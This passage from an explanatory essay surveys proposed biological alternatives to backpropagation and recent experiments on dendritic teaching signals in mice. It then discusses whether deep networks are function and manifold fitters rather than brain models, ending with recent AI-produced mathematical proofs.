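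Reward is another source of teaching signals, because dopamine spreads widely and can strengthen recently active synapses. But in the two-layer example, one signal sent to every unit could indicate only that the answer was poor, not that H1 should be more active and H2 less. A network can still learn from such a signal by varying its activity at random and keeping the changes that lead to reward. Lillicrap and colleagues explain that this learning is slower in large networks because the effect of any one neuron is harder to estimate when more neurons vary at once.

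### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return connections need not match the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. If these are 0.3 for H1 and 0.5 for H2 in the example, the hidden units receive 0.24 and 0.40 instead of 0.64 and −0.32, so H2's signal has the wrong sign. Together the two signals still help slightly, because raising H1 by 0.24 adds 0.192 to the output, while raising H2 by 0.40 subtracts only 0.16.

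Learning then improves the feedback. H2's feedback weight is positive, so training makes H2 more active on inputs where the output is too low and less active where it is too high. The output weight from H2 grows when the error and H2's activity are both positive, so it drifts upwards, towards the sign of the feedback weight. After three updates on the example, the weight has moved from −0.40 to −0.15 and the error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.10. The forward weights come to fit the feedback weights, so neither has to be copied from the other. For this to work in general, the random feedback signal should on average lie within 90 degrees of the backpropagation signal.

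On a standard test with handwritten digits, feedback alignment got 2.1 per cent of the images wrong and backpropagation 2.4 per cent. Feedback alignment's error was 2.4 per cent when Lillicrap and colleagues randomly deleted half of the forward and half of the feedback connections, so that two connected units had a return path only by chance. They also trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,500 units each, which got 1.8 per cent wrong even though its units fired at random in an all-or-none way and errors arrived continuously.

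Handwritten digits are an easy test. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues tried feedback alignment on a harder one, ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. A network trained this way misclassified about 93 per cent of the test images, against 71 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Random feedback evidently provides some useful information, but too little for a hard problem.

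A better method also avoids copying weights. In 1994 John Kolen and Jordan Pollack noticed that if a forward weight and its return weight receive the same change at every step, and both decay slightly, the difference between them shrinks. With a decay of 1 per cent per step, a difference of 1.2 falls to 0.44 after 100 steps. The change is the product of signals at the two ends of the connection, so both synapses could have access to it. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout, Lillicrap and colleagues reported that this method and a related one nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet.

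The weight transport problem has a solution, but it requires each forward connection to be paired with a feedback connection, and biologists have not found such systematic pairing so far. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) still treats the need for matching weights as a significant limitation, although other proposals have partly addressed the problems of separate phases and non-local signals.

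### Errors as changes in activity

Another family of models represents an error as the difference between two states of the same neurons. In the contrastive version that Whittington and Bogacz describe, the network first makes its prediction, and each synapse weakens in proportion to the activity at its two ends. Then the correct answer replaces the predicted output, and each synapse strengthens by the same formula. For the weight from H2 to the output, the weakening is 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 and the strengthening is 0.1 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 0.15. The net change of 0.12 equals the backpropagation update, and both steps use only local activity.

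But the synapse needs something to switch it between weakening and strengthening. Whittington and Bogacz mention that the hippocampal theta rhythm might separate the two phases. In another version, the output moves gradually from the prediction to the target, and synapses respond to the rate of change. This requires only one rule, but plasticity must still stop while the network is only predicting.

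In predictive coding, each layer has value cells, which hold the layer's activity, and error cells, which respond to the difference between that activity and what the layer below predicts. When the output is set to the correct answer, the value cells change their activity until the effects of the errors on both sides balance. Each hidden error then equals the output error multiplied by the connecting weight, as in the backward pass of backpropagation.

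In the example, the output error settles at 0.44 instead of 0.8, because the hidden activities shift and bring the predicted output closer to the target. The hidden errors settle at 0.36 for H1 and −0.18 for H2, with the same signs and two-to-one ratio as the backpropagation terms of 0.64 and −0.32. Each weight then changes by the product of the activity at one end and the error at the other. The updates differ from backpropagation's because the hidden activities have shifted too. The model has no separate learning mode, because without a target the errors fall to zero and the weights stop changing.

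The cortex contains cells that behave like error cells. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the scene. Some cells in the upper layers of the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch between the running and the still picture. Max and colleagues list similar responses in people, monkeys and birds. These responses fit predictive coding, but they don't show that error cells change any synapse. The textbook version of predictive coding also pairs each error cell with one value cell, and Whittington and Bogacz concede that real neurons connect more diffusely.

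Max and colleagues drop the one-to-one pairing. In their circuit, upper-layer pyramidal cells signal errors and layer 5 cells represent the stimulus. Both populations run in continuous time and learn constantly. Max and colleagues report that the circuit learns a wide range of tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and scales to many areas. They assume that errors and ordinary signals add almost linearly in the cell body, which they acknowledge is doubtful for layer 5 cells with calcium spikes.

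In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued that this kind of settling is an advantage over backpropagation. Under their principle of prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it ought to have after learning, then changes its weights to preserve that activity. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. If an ear injury stops the bear from hearing the water, it should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

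Suppose one hidden unit links the sight to the expected sound and smell, and all the weights are 1. The sound turns out to be 0 and the smell 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step of backpropagation lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.64, but also lowers the expected smell to 0.80 because it weakens the shared connection. In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at two thirds, which leaves the expected smell too low, and the weight to the smell rises to compensate. The expected sound falls to 0.85 and the expected smell only to 0.97. Relative to the improvement in the expected sound, backpropagation lowers the expected smell about three times as much as prospective configuration does.

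Song and colleagues reported that their method learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when there were few of them and when the task kept changing. Animals learn under these conditions, so the result is a reason to take the theory seriously. The method also reproduced patterns from several experiments on human and animal learning. The networks were small, though, and in a 2024 benchmark by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues, predictive coding matched backpropagation in modest-sized image networks but fell behind in deeper ones.

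### Errors in dendrites and bursts

A third proposal uses the shape of the pyramidal cell. Ordinary input arrives near the cell body and feedback arrives in the tuft, so one neuron could hold a signal and its error in different places. In a 2018 model by João Sacramento, Walter Senn and colleagues, local inhibitory cells learn to predict the feedback and cancel it, and they cancel all of it if the network's output is right. When the output is wrong, some feedback remains in the tuft, and this error changes the synapses near the cell body.

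Max and colleagues criticise this design because it needs inhibitory cells that copy the activity of pyramidal cells exactly. In their simulations, models of this kind also failed to scale beyond two areas.

Bursts could solve the problem of negative errors. In a model that Alexandre Payeur, Richard Naud and colleagues published in 2021, feedback to the tuft changes how often a cell fires a burst instead of a single spike, and synapses change according to how far that fraction is from its recent average. Suppose a cell usually bursts in two of every ten events. If feedback raises this to four, its active synapses strengthen in proportion to the two extra bursts, and if feedback lowers it to one, they weaken. The number of events can carry the ordinary signal at the same time, so the cell needs no separate learning phase.

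*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives different types of inhibitory cell a role in this scheme. Feedback from higher areas controls bursting by altering the balance of excitation and inhibition in the dendrites. The model learned image recognition and reward-based tasks while input kept arriving. One testable prediction is that inhibitory cells limit how many independent error signals an area can receive, which would explain why the density of these cells varies across the cortex.

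### Teaching signals in living mice

These models all require different neurons to receive different teaching signals. To look for these signals, experimenters need to know which neurons should become more active, and in most tasks nobody does. Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this problem by choosing those neurons themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026).

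The experiment used layer 5 pyramidal cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain. In each of six mice, the researchers chose two intermingled groups of four or five cells, called P+ and P−. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the average activity of P+ minus that of P−. The mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, so extra activity in P+ reduced the error and extra activity in P− increased it. The mice improved over two weeks, mainly because the P− cells became quieter while the P+ cells stayed about as active as before.

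The researchers recorded calcium signals near the cell body and higher up the apical dendrite, 15 times a second at each site. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the dendritic signal from the cell-body signal. Their measure was the actual dendritic signal minus the predicted one. If a cell-body signal of 10 normally goes with a dendritic signal of 8, an event with a cell-body signal of 10 and a dendritic signal of 11 scores +3.

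This measure was higher in P+ cells while the error was shrinking than while it was growing, and P− cells showed the opposite pattern. This held in all six mice. A single reward signal broadcast to every cell would have moved both groups in the same direction. A decoder using the measure distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63 per cent accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome and 57 per cent in the two seconds before it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

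Francioni and colleagues then used light to activate cells in layer 1, the top layer, that inhibit the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn normally. Mark Harnett, who led the team, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that reinforcement through neuromodulators is inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

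The opposite signals are strong evidence for neuron-specific feedback, but they do not identify the algorithm, because predictive coding and burst models would predict them too. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, not its size, unlike the error signals in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues do not know whether the signals come from higher areas, neuromodulators or local circuits, or whether they change synapses or only affect the cell's activity at the time. Suppressing the dendrites could also disrupt performance on the task in ways unrelated to teaching. The chosen cells controlled the screen directly, like an output layer, so the experiment did not test whether errors pass back through several layers.

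Another experiment, in a different part of the cortex, complicates this account. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained 22 mice to lick a left or right spout after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. The left spout now stood in the tongue's old path to the right one, and the typical share of right-cued trials in which a mouse touched the left spout by mistake rose from 6 to 42 per cent. The mice corrected themselves only some of the time, so the researchers could separate responses to the error from responses to the correction.

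The additional activity in the tuft dendrites accompanied corrective action, not error alone, whereas a pure error signal should appear whether or not the animal corrects itself. The tufts also followed the instructing sounds more closely than the cell bodies did, while the cell bodies followed the timing of the lick as well. Scheib and colleagues imaged tufts and cell bodies on alternate days, so they compared two populations instead of two parts of the same cell. These results may mean that tuft activity helps control movement as well as learning, or that its role differs between areas.

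### Several rules in one neuron

Backpropagation applies one formula to every weight, but real neurons seem to use several. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025, *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*) followed individual synapses on layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the motor cortex of mice. Over two weeks, the mice learned to press a lever at a tone for water (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). One fluorescent sensor showed when glutamate reached a synapse, and another showed calcium activity in the receiving cell.

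Synapses on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses. When the researchers prevented the cells from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones were unaffected.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* quotes Takaki Komiyama, the senior author, as saying that the finding fundamentally changes how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That goes further than the data, which show which local events predict a stronger synapse but not how the cell's synapses come to serve the task. Both rules could work alongside a teaching signal, for example if feedback to the apical dendrite influenced when the cell fires. But a theory that gives all of a neuron's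 synapses the same learning rule is wrong for these cells.

Learning can affect parts of the same neuron differently. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound. Responses to the sound grew in the tuft dendrites of auditory cortex cells but not in their basal dendrites, and the cells fired more. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) reports that fear learning in mice rearranged inhibitory synapses on the dendrites of CA1 cells and stabilised those at the start of the axon, where spikes begin.

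Learning also changes the dendrites themselves. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* (2024) lists changes in ion channel density among the mechanisms of plasticity, and notes that when synapses on CA1 cells strengthen, the nearby dendrite becomes more excitable. A cell may therefore have more ways to learn than in the work of Beniaguev and colleagues, who treated the physics of its dendrites as fixed.

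### Whether backpropagation is the better algorithm

Much of this research assumes that the brain must have something nearly as good as backpropagation. Hinton, who spent decades looking for a way the cortex could implement it, has come to suspect that the brain's method is worse. In interviews in 2023 he pointed out that large language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet held far more general knowledge than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation packs more information into each connection.

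This comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two learners receive very different amounts of data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years encounters fewer than a billion. The model's broader knowledge could come entirely from its additional data. It also had about 39 tokens for each weight, while a person with 100 trillion synapses lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, or one second for every 40,000 synapses. Hinton himself has stressed this difference. An algorithm that can store a lot of data in few connections may be poor at learning from little data with many connections, the case in which Song and colleagues found an advantage for their alternative.

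Hinton also argues that digital models can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a network can each read different text, average their weight changes and all benefit from everything read. Brains cannot do this because each is wired differently, so one person's synapse strengths would not work in another person's brain. This powerful advantage comes from having identical digital copies and would apply to any learning rule that used them.

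In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, a learning rule for hardware that cannot run backpropagation. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for real data and low for false data, such as an image with the wrong label. In Hinton's tests it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well on several small problems.

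No biologically plausible rule has yet trained a network on the scale of a modern language model. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest demonstrations all rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They also observe that today's chips handle large blocks of simultaneous arithmetic well but sparse, local, irregular updates badly. A rule that suits neurons may therefore perform poorly on a GPU, so its failure to scale on one is only weak evidence that the brain does not use it.

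## Deep networks as fitters of functions and manifolds

Whether or not a brain does anything like backpropagation, engineers use it for one purpose, which is to make a number smaller. That number, the loss, measures how far a network's outputs are from the outputs its trainers want. For a network f with parameters θ (all its weights and biases) and n examples, each an input x_i with a correct output y_i, a common choice is

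loss(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i ( f(x_i; θ) − y_i )²

Language models are also fitted by minimizing a loss, but with a different formula. The examples are stretches of text, the correct output is the next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. Developers then usually train the model further, again adjusting its parameters, to improve scores for whole answers.

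Nothing in these formulas refers to neurons. If f is a straight line, wx + b, minimising the squared error gives the ordinary line of best fit, and f could also be a polynomial or a sum of sine waves. Many researchers therefore see deep networks as flexible formulas that engineers fit to data, and the word "neural" as a leftover from 1943. To judge that view, we need to know what such formulas can fit and why they so often give correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.

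### What one hidden layer can fit

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1. The units can use any continuous function σ that tends to 0 on the left and to 1 on the right, and the network's output is

G(x) = Σ_j α_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

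The case of a single input shows why this is plausible. With a large weight, σ becomes nearly a vertical step, and the bias sets its position. Ten such steps of suitable heights add up to a staircase that stays within 0.1 of x² everywhere between 0 and 1, and 100 steps stay within 0.01.

Cybenko's proof assumes that there is a continuous function that networks cannot approximate, and derives a contradiction. Because it does not construct an approximation, such as a staircase, it gives neither the weights nor the number of units that a particular function needs. The theorem also holds only if the number of units and the size of the weights are unlimited.

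Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the activation function need not be S-shaped, as any continuous, bounded, nonconstant function works. ReLU is unbounded, but relu(x) − relu(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 and stays there, and Hornik notes that one such bounded combination is enough to extend the result. Polynomial activation functions don't work. For example, if every unit squares its weighted sum, adding more units still gives only quadratic functions.

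Sums of sines and cosines are also universal approximators, so the property is not unique to units that look like neurons. Cybenko remarks that the theorem merely generalises approximation by such sums.

The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training has to find them using only the target function's values at the examples. Suppose the examples have whole-number inputs and follow y = x. The function x + sin(πx) also fits every example perfectly, yet at 2.5 it gives 3.5. Networks can approximate both functions, and the loss on the examples is the same for both.

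In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, although they could only do so by memorising them. Trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly. Flexibility therefore can't explain their success on new inputs. Something in the data, the design or the training procedure must lead networks to fit functions like x rather than x + sin(πx).

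### Why depth helps

Part of what the design contributes is easiest to see in ReLU networks. Take the two-layer network that illustrated backpropagation, with its original weights. H1 computes relu(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂), H2 computes relu(−0.5x₁ + x₂), and the output is 0.8 × H1 − 0.4 × H2. For each set of active units, the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

| Active units | Network output |
|---|---|
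| H1 and H2 | 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂ |
| H1 only | 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ |
| H2 only | 0.2x₁ − 0.4x₂ |
| Neither | 0 |

The plane of possible inputs divides into four wedges. The output forms a flat surface over each wedge, and the surfaces meet at the edges. Every feedforward ReLU network is piecewise linear like this one, though a large network has far more pieces. Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies signals together.

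If a network has one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one kink, so n units give at most n + 1 straight pieces. Adding layers does much better, as the tent function shows:

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1/2 only the first term is active, and T(x) = 2x. Beyond 1/2 both terms are active, and T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. So T rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1.

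A second, identical layer takes T(x) as its input and computes T(T(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. The two layers together make four linear pieces from four units. Each further layer adds two units and doubles the number of pieces, so k layers give 2^k pieces from 2k units. Ten layers make 1,024 pieces with 20 units, whereas a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units. Matus Telgarsky used this function in 2015 to prove that depth can save exponentially many units.

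The 20-layer network has only about 120 adjustable numbers, so it can't place its million pieces independently, and every tent is a copy of the others. Depth helps when the target function is made of steps that repeat or build on one another. Depth also makes the function more sensitive to its input. After ten layers, every piece has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, so a change of 0.001 in the input can move the output from 0 to 1. Training may also fail to find these weights, even though they exist.

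### Data that fill little of their space

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so a network that classifies such images is a function of 150,528 variables. Covering every combination of just two values per variable would take 2^150,528 images. If the correct label could vary freely with all the variables, no training set would be useful.

According to the manifold hypothesis, real data occupy only a thin part of this space. If a cup is photographed as it rotates on a turntable, each photograph is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, but only the angle changes, so the photographs lie along a closed curve. If the brightness of the lamp also varies, they lie on a two-dimensional surface. Photographs of the world vary in many more ways, but perhaps in far fewer than 150,528.

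Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated how many. Their method uses the distances from one picture to its nearest neighbours. On a curve, the number of neighbours within a given radius grows in proportion to the radius. On a surface it grows with the square of the radius, and in 30 dimensions with the 30th power, so most neighbours within any given distance are nearly that far away. If T_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

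dimension = 1 / ( average of ln(T_k / T_j) over the k − 1 nearer neighbours )

If the three nearest pictures are at distances 0.3, 0.7 and 1, the two logarithms are 1.20 and 0.36, their average is 0.78, and the estimate is 1.3, close to a curve. At distances 0.90, 0.95 and 1, it is about 13. Pope and colleagues combined such estimates over whole image sets:

| Image set | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension |
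|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

The ranges come from using 3 to 20 neighbours. To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to pictures of dogs from an image generator. They varied only ten of the generator's input numbers, so the pictures could have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled around ten.

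They also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained an 18-layer network to tell basenjis from beagles in generated images, varying the number of free inputs to the image generator from 16 to 128 while keeping the image size fixed. With more free inputs, the network needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. When they kept the free inputs at 128 and enlarged the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, the number of examples needed hardly changed. Real image sets with higher intrinsic dimension also generally needed more examples, with some exceptions when examples were few.

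The absolute figures are less reliable than this pattern. They change with the number of neighbours, and two other estimators that Pope and colleagues tried gave unreasonable results for some images. Pope and colleagues also concede that no one can be sure a given data set lies near a manifold.

Even 30 dimensions are hard to cover with examples. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million images, which would make a 30-dimensional grid with only about 1.6 points per axis. The manifold hypothesis therefore makes learning from examples conceivable, but does not by itself explain why a million examples are enough.

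### Between the examples or beyond them

People who call networks curve fitters often add that they only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) dispute this using a strict definition, under which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside or on the edge of the convex hull of the training examples. The hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band would make around them. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in data sets with more than 100 dimensions, new points almost surely never fall within the hull, which would mean that every successful network extrapolates.

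In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary, so most new points land there. The outer 5 per cent of the radius holds about 10 per cent of a disc's area, but 79 per cent of the volume of a 30-dimensional ball and over 99 per cent in 100 dimensions. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed in 1988 that if points are scattered evenly through a ball of d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2) of them before any is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others. For 100 dimensions that is about 10¹⁵ points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that generalising from data of high intrinsic dimension requires extrapolation, even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

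However, the definition ignores the manifold. If the known points are 100 evenly spaced points on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon inside the circle, so every new point on the circle lies outside the hull and counts as extrapolation. Yet if the radius is 1, every new point is within 0.0005 of the hull and within 1.8 degrees of a known point. With more known points the task becomes trivial, but every new point still counts as extrapolation.

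When the AI researcher François Chollet says that networks interpolate, he means that they interpolate along the manifold. Averaging two photographs of the turning cup pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, but moving halfway along the curve gives a picture of the cup at the angle in between. Chollet's claim is therefore compatible with what Balestriero and colleagues say about convex hulls. They also conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will generalise.

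Chollet's version also has a weakness, because nobody can write down the manifold of photographs. If "on the manifold" comes to mean "wherever the network is right", no result could disprove the claim that networks only interpolate. The claim needs an independent measure of distance from the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) partly provides one by using the features that a trained network extracts instead of the raw pixels. Even in a 64-dimensional feature space, image classification required extrapolation, which the paper calls "significant yet limited".

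Extrapolation is also more feasible in theory than people often assume. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves this for a class of functions with infinitely many variables. With one variable, the error inside the sampled region shrinks exponentially as the approximation grows, but stable extrapolation outside it has a much slower rate. With infinitely many variables, the rate inside the region is already of this slower kind, and stable extrapolation can achieve the same kind of rate, though it may be slower still. The proof covers functions that meet exact structural conditions, and nobody knows whether a function that decides if a picture shows a dog meets them.

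### Curved shapes inside language models

Researchers have begun to find manifolds inside trained networks that are simpler than the manifold of all photographs, which may be impossible to describe. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers that successive layers read and add to. If the model uses some quantity, these lists may trace out a definite shape as that quantity changes.

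*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a task that language models learn from ordinary text, deciding where to break a line in a passage of fixed width. If lines hold 80 characters, the current one has 74, and the next word needs seven, the model should start a new line, so it must track the character count. The count lies on a one-dimensional curve that ripples through a space of a few dimensions. This is a compromise between a straight line, on which 74 and 75 would be nearly indistinguishable, and a separate dimension for each count, which would use too much of the model's capacity. Several components of the model together move and compare such curves to decide whether to break the line.

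Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a map of the night sky in most of the openly available models they examined, which had roughly 100 billion parameters. They tested each map by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position from the rest. In the better cases the typical error was 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing. They also checked that the maps were not flat charts that correlate with the sphere. Even 12 degrees is too coarse for astronomy, but nobody trained these models specifically on star positions.

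A shape that researchers can decode might still play no part in what the model does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests this by finding curves for concepts such as temperature and pushing the model's internal state along them. It reports that the outputs, such as the words the model uses to describe a temperature, change smoothly and predictably. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2 the estimated mean and spread of a set of numbers lie on a curved surface, so the direction that signals a larger mean changes as the mean changes.

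In three small models, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states near any one point lie on an almost flat surface. This is compatible with the sky map, because a surface can curve overall and still be nearly flat up close, as a football pitch is on the round Earth.

These findings show that deep networks literally fit manifolds, at least for a handful of quantities. Fitting can mean recovering the structure behind the data, such as the roundness of the sky, as well as drawing a line through points.

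### The case for "fitter, not brain model"

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, first published in 2017, states that deep-learning models are not models of the brain and explains them geometrically instead. It compares the data to a red and a blue sheet of paper crumpled together into a ball, where each sheet is a class. Each layer of a network makes a simple movement, and training finds a sequence of movements that smooths the sheets out until a straight cut can separate them.

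The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, also recommends thinking of feedforward networks as "function approximation machines" that occasionally borrow an insight from neuroscience. The online textbook chapter *Neural Networks* says that the analogy with the brain is useful for teaching but "quickly breaks down", because artificial units lack spike timing and dendrites and because backpropagation requires exact error signals from a single global loss. The chapter also says that there is no evidence of such signals in brains. That claim now needs some qualification, because Francioni and colleagues have found neuron-specific teaching signals in mice, although not a global loss.

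The best argument for this position is that it requires the fewest assumptions. Everything described so far, from universal approximation to the doubling of the tents, follows from the formulas and the data. Deleting every mention of the brain from a deep-learning textbook would change no theorem or algorithm. Saying that a network is also a model of the brain adds a claim, which needs evidence beyond the fact that the network works.

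Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of cause and effect, made a different complaint in 2018, when he told Quanta Magazine that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". The charge has a precise meaning in Pearl's theory, which arranges questions on a ladder. The lowest rung asks what tends to go with what, the next asks what would happen if someone intervened, and the highest asks what would have happened if things had been different. Data from the lower rungs don't determine the answers on the higher ones.

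A function fitted to observations can fail to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose that over 100 days a barometer's needle is low on 30, with rain on 24 of them, and high on 70, with rain on seven. A perfect fit gives an 80 per cent chance of rain when the needle is low and 10 per cent when it is high. Now someone bends the needle so that it always reads low. The fitted formula predicts 80 rainy days in the next 100, but the needle doesn't affect the weather, so about 31 days will be rainy, as before. No number of further records of the same kind would correct the formula; that would take an experiment or some prior knowledge of how barometers work.

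### Brains as fitters

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein of Princeton University accept this description of deep networks and apply it to the brain as well. The Next Web's *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain than we thought* (2020) reports on their article "Direct Fit to Nature", which appeared that year in the journal *Neuron*. Neuroscientists have generally hoped to explain the brain with simple, interpretable models. Hasson and colleagues argue that evolution and learning adjust a huge number of parameters step by step until the result works, without favoring simple models, as training does with a network.

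Hasson and Nastase's argument depends on how densely a learner's examples cover the situations it meets. A learner with few examples must guess the rule and extrapolate, but with enough examples, most new situations fall between old ones, and "mindless" interpolation beats a simple rule that leaves much of the variation unexplained. People get more examples than it seems. The researchers say that a child hears several million words a year, and that someone may see thousands of examples of an everyday category in that time, each from thousands of viewpoints. People also do badly outside their experience, as many do when they first drive in snow. Where networks fail on rare cases, Hasson and Nastase recommend sampling as animals do, by moving around and seeking out novelty, instead of adding more ordinary pictures.

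If brains also work by fitting data, then fitting data doesn't distinguish neural networks from brains. But this proposal is a framework, not an experimental result, and it leaves questions open. We don't know what in the brain corresponds to the loss function. If images really have dozens of dimensions, "dense" sampling can't mean dense along every one. Language models need far more words than a person ever encounters, so if both are fitters, the brain gets something from its body, senses or inherited structure that a language model has to make up for with text.

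A description of training also does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Small networks can learn to add hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on this kind of addition learn different methods, depending on details of their design. One method in effect starts at 9 and turns the hand through five more hours. Another finds the point halfway between 9 and 5 on the dial, which lies in the direction of 7, and doubles the 7 to get 14, or 2. The halfway method struggles with 9 plus 3, because the midpoint is then the centre of the dial and has no direction. Both networks fitted the same addition table by minimising the same kind of loss, so calling them curve fitters is correct but does not explain how either one adds.

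For the same reason, a good fit is no evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, the networks that imitate a simulated layer 5 cell are not built like it. Similar shapes in the activity of brains and artificial networks are also weak evidence. In mice, the activity of the cells that track head direction traces out a ring, and some language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Directions and weekdays are both cyclic, and a ring is the natural way to represent any cyclic quantity.

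### Curve fitting and ability

Many people take "only curve fitting" to mean that there is a limit on what a system can do, and some early remarks did state limits. In a 2017 essay on the limitations of deep learning, Chollet wrote that these models could not program or do anything else that requires reasoning, however much data they received. In 2020 Hasson and Nastase told TechTalks, in an article The Next Web later republished, that people learn abstract rules and extrapolate in ways that the networks of the time could not. They gave calculus and the discovery of physical laws as examples.

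These limits have not held. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its Claude models wrote the proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The mathematics was not new, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. But the proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, each proved exactly, and it is hard to describe that as a loose match to examples.

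A result of 2 December 2026 was new mathematics. A transformation of a space leaves a subspace invariant if it never moves a point out of that subspace. For example, a rotation about a vertical axis keeps the axis and the horizontal plane invariant. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space over the complex numbers has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A bounded linear operator is a transformation that respects addition and never stretches anything beyond a fixed factor. The Hilbert space here is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in more general spaces.

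Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes Anthropic's five-page paper, which lists Claude as its author. The paper resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem, which the paper credits.

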